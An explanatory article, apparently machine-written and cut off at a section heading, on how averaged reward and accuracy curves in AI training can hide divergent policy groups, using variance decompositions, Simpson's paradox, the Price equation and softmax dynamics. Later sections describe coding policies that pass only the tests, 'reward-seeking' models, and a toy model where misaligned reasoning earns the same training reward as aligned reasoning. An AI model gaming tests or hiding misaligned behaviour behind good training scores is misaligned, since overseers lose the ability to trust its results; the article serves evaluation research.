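# How averaged reward and accuracy curves can hide groups of AI policies that behave in opposite ways

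## What is averaged in a reward or accuracy curve?

Researchers usually report an AI system's training progress as a single line on a graph, called a training curve or learning curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of training steps. The vertical axis shows an average, either of the system's reward or of its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match an answer key. A rising curve is the standard evidence that training worked.

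A point at 55% on an accuracy curve might be the average of ten policies. A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its outputs. A language model is a policy once its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its network, stop changing. All ten policies might score 55%, or five might score 95% and the other five 15%. The average is 55% in both cases, so the point is at the same height.

Evaluators who see only the averaged point will tend to picture ten similar policies, each right about 55% of the time. If five of the policies are good and five are bad, none of them performs that way. Someone who installs one at random is equally likely to get a system that is nearly always right or one that is wrong on 85% of the questions. The evaluators may also dismiss the training method as mediocre when half the policies it produces are very good. They are then likely to try to improve the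 training, which is what ten policies at 55% would need, when five good and five bad policies mostly need a test that tells them apart.

### How training produces the numbers

Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first, the thermostat's policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns more reward, so over many trials reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards that pattern. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer, so one prompt with one answer makes a complete episode.

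*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for language models in three steps. The training program samples answers to a prompt from the model, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions and compared every answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question. The average reward for one step is therefore an average over 512 answers.

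When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, average reward equals accuracy. The two can differ when the reward has other components. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside prescribed tags, and gave this the same weight as correctness, so the total reward could rise through better formatting alone.

Supervised fine-tuning needs no scores, because the trainers collect example answers and adjust the model to reproduce them. This stage often comes before reinforcement learning, which then starts from a model that already has certain tendencies. During training, the trainers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a policy, and an accuracy curve plots the accuracy of successive checkpoints on the same test, preferably a held-out test, whose questions were not used in training.

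A training run carries out a training recipe once from start to finish, and its random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements. In the experiments in *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026), the seed set the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the data, and repeating a seed on the same hardware reproduced the result bit for bit. A new seed gives a new policy from the same recipe. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compares the recipe to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained system to an individual rat. An average over runs describes the recipe, but the user of a finished model gets only one of the systems it produced.

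### The four levels of averaging

Each scored answer has four indices: the run $r$ that produced the policy, the prompt type $t$, the question $q$, and the attempt $k$, since a model can answer the same question many times. Its score, $a_{r,t,q,k}$, is 1 or 0. A plotted point is the mean of these scores over all four indices, or over as many of them as the researchers varied. A unit is anything the mean is taken over, and a group is a set of units that behave like each other but differently from the rest. Groups can form along any of the four indices.

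The smallest unit averaged in these curves is a single attempt at a question. DeepSeek tested its models on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, by sampling 64 answers to each question and calculating the share that were correct. This average accuracy, called pass@1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Sampled answers to one question can also fall into groups. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a small language model that splits in this way by fine-tuning it on example answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob, until it answered as each about half the time. On questions labelled "Distribution: A", Alice answers and Bob refuses. Someone who looked only at the scores would see a middling success rate and might well think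 the model was unsure of the answer. Each answer scores either 1 or 0, whatever the reason for it, so the split is visible only in the text of the answers.

At the level of questions, the opening example carries over to a single policy. The policy might have a 55% chance on every question, or a 95% chance on half of them and 15% on the rest. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation that matter here:

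$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance between answers to one question}$$

If every question has a 55% chance of being answered correctly, the variance between questions is 0 and the variance between answers to the same question is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. In the divided case, the variance between questions is 0.40² = 0.16 and the variance between answers to the same question averages 0.0875, so the total is also 0.2475. With one answer per question, even the spread of the scores is the same, so only repeated answers to the same questions can distinguish the two cases.

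Changes on different questions also cancel out in real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers to each question with the padding and 20 without. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, changed by 0.0 percentage points. After correction for sampling noise, accuracy on each question changed by an average of 4.3 points, ignoring direction, and the tenth of questions with the largest drops lost an average of 19.7 points. The study compared two conditions rather than two moments in training, but each point on an accuracy curve is also an average over questions.

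Every point on a curve is also usually measured on the same questions, which limits what even a wide gap between two curves can show. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model's answers vary and the gap is stable, it may mean little, because chance in which 100 questions were chosen shifts a score by about 5 questions either way.

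A curve can also average over types of prompt. Barzdukas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their Alice-and-Bob model on only the prompts labelled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those prompts and fell from 40% to 0% on prompts labelled B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. A curve for the A prompts alone shows only the improvement. A curve that pools the two labels equally would fall from 40% to about 32%, which looks like a mild general decline. Sorting the pooled results by question would not reveal the cause, because each question occurs under both labels. Sorting by run would not reveal it either, because the published results are means over five seeds, and a mean of 0% on the B prompts is possible only if every seed ended at 0% on them.

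The largest unit that a curve can average over is a whole training run. Sumit and colleagues report one recipe whose three runs average 57.1%, though one of them scored 0.9%. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve shows a single run, so it doesn't average over runs, but it also gives no information about how a second run would have gone.

Disaggregation means showing results separately for each unit or group. It reveals differences only along the index the evaluator chooses to keep, because the results are still averaged over the others. In the constructed case below, each of two runs handles one type of prompt perfectly and fails completely on the other.

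| | Prompt type A | Prompt type B | Average by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Run 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average by prompt type | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who breaks the results down only by run, or only by prompt type, finds 50% in each category and might report in good faith that they had looked for groups and found none. The split appears in the four inner cells, which show each run's result on each prompt type. Barzdukas and colleagues produced something close to this split. When they trained the same starting model on B prompts, it learned to answer as Bob and refuse on A prompts.

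The effects of questions and runs can be confounded in the same way. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared eighteen models that different training efforts had produced from two base models, and measured how much each had improved on mathematics problems that its base model rarely solved. Some problems tended to improve more than others across independent runs from the same base model. This shared tendency accounted for 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise accounted for only 5% and 7%. Most of the remainder, well over half of the total in both cases, was particular to the run. The list of problems that improve therefore depends largely on the run. These runs differed in training data and method as well as in seed, so repeated runs of a single recipe may agree more closely.

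### Groups that differ, groups that lag and opposed groups

Finding groups behind an average is not in itself alarming, as almost any average has some. What matters is how they are related.

Often the groups differ only in degree. DeepSeek broke down DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by five levels of difficulty. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95% and level 5 from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there. The average shows the right direction of change for every level but the wrong size for nearly all of them. Small differences between such groups can also depend on very few questions. Level 1 had only 43 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy occasionally fell below that of harder levels, which DeepSeek attributes to one or two unsolved problems.

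In the same figures, Level 5 ended near where the easy levels had been since early in training. A snapshot from the first part of the run would have shown a wide gap that later mostly closed. Groups that reach the same end point at different times can look permanently split while one of them lags.

During training, it is hard to tell a group that will improve late from one that is stuck. *DRIVE* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for competitive programming, tracked four problems separately. Two went from 15.6% and 22% to about 80% within 60 steps, one rose from 12% to 36.7%, and one stayed at 12.5% throughout. The average of the four rises from about 16% to about 52%, which doesn't match the result for any of them. The flat curve for the last problem doesn't show whether more training would have helped. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation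 and nothing else. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. The two reward curves would have looked much the same for those first 40 steps.

Two groups are opposed when one does what the other avoids. The A and B prompts are the clearest case so far, because the training that improved the answers on A also produced the refusals on B, and more of it would not have made the responses to A and B alike. In the opening example of ten policies, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the five at 15% are opposed to the others. They might have a settled habit of refusing or choosing wrong answers, or they might have learned very little.

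Results on different problems can also move in opposite directions during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training without an answer key, in which the model's most common answer is treated as correct. It sorts problems by comparing how often that answer was actually right over the first three checkpoints and over the last five. Problems that went from mostly wrong to mostly right count as "learned", and those that went the other way count as "degraded". Equal numbers of each would leave the average almost flat.

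Measuring change can also miss groups, because groups can differ widely without changing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) constructs a set of test items on which nothing changes between two conditions, so every measure of change is zero, even though ten of the items have an expected loss of 0.80 in both. To find such groups, an evaluator has to look at each unit's value as well as how much it has changed.

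## How can the average rise while groups move in opposite directions?

An average over two groups rises whenever the gain in one group outweighs the loss in the other. If a share $w$ of the units belongs to group 1 and the rest to group 2, and the groups' accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, then the average accuracy is

$$m = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_2$$

Suppose two equal-sized groups of policies start at 50% accuracy. During training, every policy in one group climbs to 98% and every policy in the other falls to 8%. The average rises from 50% to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 8% = 53%, which looks like a slight improvement on a training curve, even though half the policies gained 48 points and the other half lost 42.

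A small group can collapse with little effect on the average, because the average weights each group by its size. If accuracy falls from 90% to 0% on a tenth of the questions, the average loses 9 points, and a 10-point gain on the other questions cancels that loss.

The same arithmetic applies when every question is its own group. With one answer per question before and after, the change in accuracy is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A rise of 3 points could mean that 3% of questions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, or that 25% did and 22% went the other way. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), language models answered reworded versions of benchmark questions, and their average accuracy usually moved by 5% or less. Many individual answers still changed, as the models lost some correct answers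 and gained others.

Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, found and explained opposite movements in two small language models. The models had to predict what a speaker would do next in a conversation, such as make a suggestion or give information. Before each prediction, the researchers showed the model four labelled examples that resembled the test item. In one condition, these could come from earlier in the same conversation, so they usually included the turn just before the one being predicted. Copying that turn's label gives the right answer only when the speaker does the same thing again, so it helps on some turns and hurts on others.

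On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, access to the same conversation made one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, much more likely to copy the previous label. On turns where the speaker did something new, it wrongly repeated that label 34% of the time instead of 10% in one sample, and 38% instead of 14% in another. Its overall accuracy still rose by 3.6 points. These models were poor at the AMI task, scoring below the 23.2% they would have got by always repeating the previous label, so stronger models might copy less. An average can also stay nearly flat without any cancellation. On SGD, a collection of written dialogues, the same model's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of turn.

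Whether the average rises or falls also depends on the mix of turns. Speakers repeat the previous act in 23.2% of AMI turns but 13.5% of SGD turns. If copying raised accuracy by 20 points on repeated acts and lowered it by 5 points on new ones in both datasets, the average would rise by 0.8 points on AMI and fall by 1.6 points on SGD.

### Changes in accuracy and changes in share

In these examples, each group's share stays the same. When the shares change too, an evaluator needs to know how much of the change in the average comes from the shares and how much from changes within the groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) describes a method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates is due to their different age distributions.

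A group with share $w$ and accuracy $a$ contributes $wa$ to the average. If these become $w'$ and $a'$, its contribution changes by

$$w'a' - wa = \underbrace{\frac{w+w'}{2}\,(a'-a)}_{\text{change in accuracy}} + \underbrace{\frac{a+a'}{2}\,(w'-w)}_{\text{change in share}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the two sides are equal. Summing the contributions of all the groups splits the total change in the average into a within-group part and a share part. When the two equal-sized groups go from 50% to 98% and 8%, the share part is zero and the within-group part is 24 − 21 = 3 points.

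A change in the groups' shares can be large enough to reverse the direction of the average. In the case below, both groups get worse, but the better group grows from 30% of the total to 70%.

| | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better group | 30% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Worse group | 70% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Average | | 41% | | 64% |

The within-group part is −5 points, since both groups lost 5. The share part is 0.4 × 87.5 − 0.4 × 17.5 = 28 points. They add up to a rise of 23 points, which would look like a great success on a curve.

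This way of dividing the change is partly a convention. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, with a separate interaction term for the effect of shares and accuracies changing together. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an economics study that uses both versions, notes that the two-part formula splits this interaction equally between its parts. In the table the interaction is zero because both groups lost the same amount. If the better group had instead risen from 90% to 95%, the within-group part would be −2 points using the starting shares, +2 using the final shares and 0 using the average of the two. Reporting each group's change is therefore safer than relying on the sum.

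### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in a whole population disappears or reverses within groups of that population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives Edward Simpson's 1951 figures for a medical treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered, as did half of the untreated ones. But treated patients had a higher recovery rate than untreated patients among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (about 44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because men, who recovered more often than women, made up most of the untreated patients but a minority of the treated ones.

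In the table above, "before training" and "after training" take the place of the two treatment conditions. For a full reversal, the groups must differ in accuracy and their shares must differ between the two conditions. If the shares are the same, the average cannot rise while every group falls. So if the curve from a fixed test rises, accuracy must have improved on at least one type of question, although it may have got much worse on others. Full reversals are uncommon in randomly generated data, with a probability of no more than 3% in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But researchers who try many ways of grouping real data have many chances to find one.

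Shares do change in some measurements of AI systems. A training reward curve covers the questions the model is practising on at the time, and the training program may drop the ones it has mastered. The average could then fall while the model improves. The encyclopedia describes a similar pattern in baseball, where batters appear to have struck out more often over the years because pitchers threw more difficult pitches, even though batters got better at hitting them. Benchmarks also change in composition. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports an experiment that removed overly similar questions from benchmarks. On the most lopsided benchmarks, this shifted the same models' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

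Researchers sometimes use the name Simpson's paradox more loosely, for any pattern that pooling hides. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training language models to be less biased about one attribute makes them more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separate results for ambiguous situations showed significantly worse performance on questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The study calls this Simpson's paradox. However, if the models answered the same questions before and after training, each group's share of the questions was fixed, so gains in some other group must have offset the losses, as in the 98% and 8% example.

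Declines within groups can also be misleading. Between 1992 and 2002, the average score on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, while the average fell among students at every level of high-school grades. The encyclopedia attributes this to grade inflation. As schools graded more generously, the best students at each level moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the level they left. The declines therefore don't show that students were getting worse.

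Evaluators can create the same illusion by re-sorting questions into hard and easy groups at each checkpoint, based on how well the model does on them. Suppose four questions have success rates of 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, and those below 60% count as hard. The hard questions average 30% and the easy ones 90%. If training then raises the 50% question to 70%, it moves to the easy group. The hard group's average drops to 10% and the easy group's to 83%, although the model didn't get worse on any question. Sorting the questions once, by something that training can't affect, avoids the problem.

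### How much spread can an average hide?

The average can barely move while the units spread far apart. When the two equal groups go from 50% to 98% and 8%, the average rises by only 3 points, but the variance between units rises from 0 to 0.45² = 0.2025. In the case where both groups decline, by contrast, the average rises by 23 points, but the variance stays at 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.103.

There is a limit to the spread, and it depends on the average. Let $x$ be a unit's success rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The square of such a number is never larger than the number itself, so the average of $x^2$ cannot be larger than the average of $x$, which is $m$. The variance is the average of $x^2$ minus $m^2$, so

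$$0 \le \text{variance between units} \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The variance between units is 0 when all units have the same success rate. It reaches its maximum only if $x^2 = x$ for every unit, which means every success rate is exactly 0 or 1. The variance can take any value between 0 and this maximum. In terms of Wang's formula for the total variance, yes-or-no scores with average $m$ always have a total variance of $m(1-m)$, and at the maximum all of it lies between units.

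When the average success rate is 53%, the standard deviation between units can be anything from 0 to about 50 percentage points. An average near 0% or 100% allows much less variation. If the average is 95%, at most 5.6% of the units can have a success rate of 10% or lower, because a larger failing group would pull the average below 95% even if every other unit were perfect. If the average is 53%, as many as 52% of the units can have a success rate that low.

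### Why one answer per unit is not enough

As the earlier example of questions that average 55% showed, one yes-or-no score per unit can't reveal an unlabelled split. A unit picked at random and tested once succeeds with probability $m$ whether the units are alike or divided, so testing ten thousand units instead of a hundred only gives a more precise estimate of $m$. An evaluator could still compare groups that they already had labels for, such as two types of prompt.

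A second answer from each unit lets us estimate the variance. If the two attempts are independent, a unit succeeds twice with probability $x^2$, and the average of $x^2$ is the variance plus $m^2$. Subtracting $m^2$ from the share of units that succeed twice therefore gives the estimate.

| Result of two attempts | All units at 53% | Half at 98%, half at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 28.1% | 48.3% |
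| Right once | 49.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrong twice | 22.1% | 42.3% |

Two attempts per unit are enough to show that the units differ, but not to identify the groups. The weaker units behind the right-hand column sometimes succeed, but a population in which 58.1% of units succeed on 91.2% of attempts and the rest never succeed would produce the same percentages, to within rounding. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains the difficulty by counting equations. Two groups have three unknowns (one group's share and each group's success rate), while two attempts per unit supply only two independent equations. In general, $G$ groups have $2G-1$ unknowns and require at least that many attempts per unit, so two groups require three.

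An evaluator usually doesn't know how many groups there are either. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) points out that, without an assumption about this number, $n$ attempts per unit determine only the first $n$ moments of the success rates (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on up to $x^n$). Populations that share those moments produce identical results. More attempts reduce this uncertainty. Given enough units, the method in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) recovers the whole set of success rates with an error roughly proportional to $1/n$. Statistical tests for a split also use repeated scores of this kind.

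What counts as an attempt depends on the unit. If the units are training runs, each test question is an attempt, so an ordinary benchmark already provides hundreds of attempts per run, and the evaluator only has to keep each run's scores separate. If the units are questions, each answer is an attempt, so the model has to answer each question several times.

### The Price equation

Reinforcement learning changes an average by changing the shares of individual answers, making some more likely and others less likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for the effect on the average of any trait. This expression is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a characteristic from one generation to the next.

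The population consists of all pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$. Let $p_t(x,a)$ be the probability of a pair at training step $t$, and let $s_t(x,a)$ be its score for some trait, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average level of the trait is $T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$, where $\mathbb{E}_t$ means an average that uses the probabilities at step $t$. The reweighting $\omega = p_{t+1}/p_t$ is the factor by which an update changes a pair's probability. A pair with $\omega = 2$ has become twice as likely. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, provided that no pair starts from a probability of exactly zero. With $\Delta s = s_{t+1} - s_t$, the change in the average is

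$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T &= \mathbb{E}_{t+1}[s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, s_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\,\Delta s] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line rewrites an average over the new model's answers as a reweighted average over the old model's answers. The third line replaces the new score with the old score plus its change. The last line uses the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, and $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega] = 1$.

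Selection is positive when training makes the answers that score high on the trait more likely. Transmission is the change in the answers' scores, weighted by their new probabilities. It is zero for any trait that an evaluator can read from the prompt and the answer alone, because training can make a wrong or flattering answer less likely but can't change its score.

Transmission matters for traits inside the model because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update. Soubki and colleagues tracked one internal feature over the first three updates of training on school mathematics problems. In one run, selection raised the feature's average by 0.097 and transmission lowered it by 0.143, for a net fall of about 0.046. The signs were the same in the other two runs. Training had favoured answers with more of the feature, but someone who saw only the fall might conclude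 the opposite.

The Price equation is closely related to Kitagawa's decomposition. If we treat the two groups in the earlier table as the population's members, selection is the 28 points from the change in shares and transmission is the 5-point loss within the groups. The equation measures selection at the old accuracies and transmission at the new shares, so transmission includes any interaction between the changes in shares and accuracies.

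Soubki and colleagues also simulated a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answer. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with this quality but earned no reward itself. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The reward curve was the same in both cases, so it could not be used to tell whether the trait had become more or less common.

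The equation can explain a change only after it happens, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection processes, likewise treats the equation as accounting rather than a law of evolution.

It also accounts only for the average. If accuracy rises from 50% to 53% on every question, the covariance between $\omega$ and correctness is 0.03. If it rises to 98% on half the questions and falls to 8% on the other half, the covariance is still 0.03. We can see the difference only by calculating the covariance separately for each half, which gives +0.48 and −0.42. This requires knowing how to divide the questions, as Soubki and colleagues did when they compared prompts that contained different wrong hints.

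## Why can reinforcement learning send identical starting models to opposite behaviours?

A coding model might pass its tests by writing a general solution or by writing one that works only on those tests. If both pass every time during training, the reward favours neither. Which one the finished model uses then depends on how often it used each at the start and which answers it happened to sample early on. Two training runs with the same recipe and starting model can therefore finish with the same reward but behave in opposite ways when the tests change. The Price equation can describe such a change only after it happens, so predicting it requires a mathematical model of the training update.

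### How training reweights a mixture

Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the mixture behind their Alice-and-Bob experiments. It contains several fixed policies and expresses policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. Training changes only these weights, a process they call policy selection. Each weight depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$, called a logit, through the softmax formula

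$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

which keeps every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. If policy $i$ earns an expected reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, the average reward is $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$.

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise $R$. Increasing $\eta_i$ raises $w_i$ at the rate $w_i(1-w_i)$ and lowers every other weight $w_j$ at the rate $w_i w_j$, so

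$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \eta_i} = r_i w_i(1-w_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j w_i w_j = w_i\,(r_i - R)$$

The factor $r_i - R$ is positive for policies that earn more than the current average and negative for those that earn less. The factor $w_i$ makes the update small for rare policies, because changing the logit of a policy the model rarely expresses has little effect on the average reward.

Suppose behaviours A and B each earn a reward of 1, behaviour C earns 0, and the model starts by choosing them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.2. Before multiplying by the step size, the updates to the logits of A and B are each 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the update to C's is 0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.16.

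The factor $w_i$ may also help explain why one of the models that Clay and colleagues trained to produce a film quotation never learned to do so. In this simplified picture, a behaviour that starts at 3.5% is initially reinforced about seven times as strongly as one that starts at 0.5%.

### Concentration and amplification

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about continuous gradient ascent, in which the steps are vanishingly small and every update uses exact averages. They assume the policies don't all earn the same reward.

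The first result, concentration, is that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. A second-best policy may gain weight while it earns more than the average, but it loses weight once the average overtakes it.

The second result, amplification, is that when two policies share the highest reward but one starts out more likely, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps rising throughout training.

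The proof follows the reciprocals $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which are small for likely policies and large for unlikely ones. With $Z = \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, the update rule gives

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -e^{-\eta_i}\,w_i\,(r_i - R) = -\frac{r_i - R}{Z}$$

Two policies with the same reward have reciprocals that change at the same rate, so the gap between them, $c = v_j - v_i$, stays fixed. The ratio of their weights is

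$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_i}$$

The best policies always earn more than the average, so $v_i$ keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising. For a policy with a lower reward, the proof shows that the gap from the best policies grows without limit, which drives that policy's weight to zero.

Suppose A starts at 12%, B at 8% and C at 80%. By the time C has fallen to 3%, A has risen to 81% and B to 16%, so the ratio of A to B has grown from 1.5 to about 5.

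Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the weight finally divides among the best policies. In this model, the best policy that started with the most weight ends up with all of it, unless another best policy started with exactly the same weight. The logit updates always add up to zero, since $\sum_i w_i(r_i - R) = R - R$, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logits of the losing policies fall without limit, so the logit of at least one best policy must rise without limit, and the reciprocal of its exponential must approach zero. Only the policy that started with the most weight can do this, because the same reciprocals for the other best policies stay above its own by fixed amounts.

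### Why amplification depends on the form of the update

A different kind of gradient ascent removes the effect. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the logits. As Barzdukas and colleagues note, this cancels the factor $w_i$ in the logit update and leaves only the reward. The weights then follow the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use for competing types in a population:

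$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - R)$$

Policies with lower rewards still die out, but the ratio between two equally good policies never changes. We can see the difference by following the logarithm of that ratio, which is the difference between the two logits. If both policies earn the highest reward $r^*$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \begin{cases}(w_i - w_j)(r^* - R) & \text{ordinary gradient}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{natural gradient}\end{cases}$$

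Starting from 12% A, 8% B and 80% other behaviour, natural gradient ascent would reach 60% A and 40% B, while ordinary gradient ascent would eventually reach 100% A. Language-model training follows neither equation exactly, because it takes steps of finite size, samples its answers and adjusts network weights that all the behaviours share. We can't use the amplification theorem to predict how strongly a real model would amplify an early lead.

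A behaviour with an early lead could also pull further ahead through practice. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a toy model of whether training produces "reward-seeking" models, which habitually reason about how to obtain reward. Its dynamics resemble the replicator equation, except that the AI can get better at each way of working, and improves faster at the one it uses more. The leading behaviour could then earn more reward and extend its lead, even if the replicator equation alone would have kept the ratio between behaviours fixed. The essay describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic, including that skill at solving tasks without reward-seeking doesn't carry over to solving them with it.

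### How chance breaks a tie

When A and B start exactly level, exact updates keep them level. Every run would end as the same even mixture of the two. Real training has to estimate each update from a limited number of sampled answers, and the research group Geodesic simulated the consequences in toy models that it published in July 2026. If a step samples $G$ answers, of which $n_i$ show behaviour $i$, and their average reward is $\hat R$, the update to each logit is proportional to

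$$\frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i - \hat R)$$

The update now uses each behaviour's share of the sample in place of its true probability. If each step samples eight answers, and A, B and C start at 10%, 10% and 80%, the first sample contains unequal numbers of A and B about two times in three. It might contain two A's, no B's and six C's, for an average reward of 0.25. A's logit then rises by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, B's doesn't change and C's falls by 0.1875. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 13.6% for A, 11.3% for B and 75.0% for C. B gains a little because C falls, but A gains more, so the next sample is more likely to contain A than B.

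In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began from a tie ended with very different mixtures of the two good behaviours. The spread was narrower when each step used more samples and a lower learning rate (the step size), because both changes reduce the variance that accumulates over training. By a rough calculation, doubling the number of samples halves this variance. Halving the learning rate also halves it, because each update has a quarter of the variance but training needs about twice as many steps.

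Sampling would also disturb the ratio under natural gradient ascent, so runs could still drift apart by chance, but the average update would not widen the gap.

### A rising average over diverging runs

Suppose that A and B both earn full reward on the training tasks, but only A gives right answers on a held-out test. Researchers train many copies of the model that starts at 10%, 10% and 80%. Test accuracy equals the probability of A, so it begins at 10% in every run.

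Training treats A and B identically, so every possible run is as likely as the same run with A and B swapped. Half the runs should therefore end up mostly using A and half mostly using B. Over many runs, average test accuracy must be half the average reward at every step, rising from 10% towards 50% as reward rises from 20% towards 100%.

The table simplifies the process by limiting chance to the beginning. Early sampling leaves half the runs at 12% A and 8% B and the other half at 8% A and 12% B, with C still at 80%. All later updates use exact gradient ascent.

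| Training reward, both groups | Test accuracy, runs that lean to A | Test accuracy, runs that lean to B | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 97% | 81% | 16% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 4% | 50% |

The runs that lean towards B improve at first because probability shifts from C to both A and B. Their accuracy then falls from about 20% to 4% while the average keeps rising or levels off. The two groups have identical reward curves. With sampling throughout, the curves would differ a little by chance, and a run that favoured one behaviour would gain reward slightly faster than a balanced one, but the reward would not show whether A or B had become dominant.

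Most of the separation also comes late. Between the third row and the last, reward rises by only 3 points and average accuracy by 2, but the gap between the groups widens from 65 points to 91. Someone who stopped looking once the reward curve flattened would miss this widening.

The same average curve could appear without any split. If every step used exact averages from the tied start, each run would become an even mixture of A and B and score 50% on the test. When training uses samples instead, the sample size and step size affect how far the runs separate. Sampled training can also stall before one behaviour has replaced the other. Once C no longer appears in the samples, every answer earns the same reward, so $r_i - \hat R$ is zero and the updates stop, which might leave a run at 70% A and 30% B.

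The average should approach 50% over many runs, but the researchers may have only a few. If each run ends almost entirely at A or B, three runs have a one-in-four chance of all ending the same way. The average would then be close to 100% or 0%, and the researchers would see no sign of a split.

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to a model's reasons for acting. Its toy model has three patterns of thought: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The last two do equally well on the training tasks but behave differently elsewhere. Each pattern has its own expected reward, so the softmax update applies to patterns of thought as it does to actions. Geodesic ran exact updates from three starting points that differed in the split between aligned and misaligned thinking. All three runs looked the same during training, but only the one that began with more aligned thinking behaved well outside it.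 The starting split decided the outcome in these runs, but sampling would decide it if the split were even.

### When the shortcut earns more

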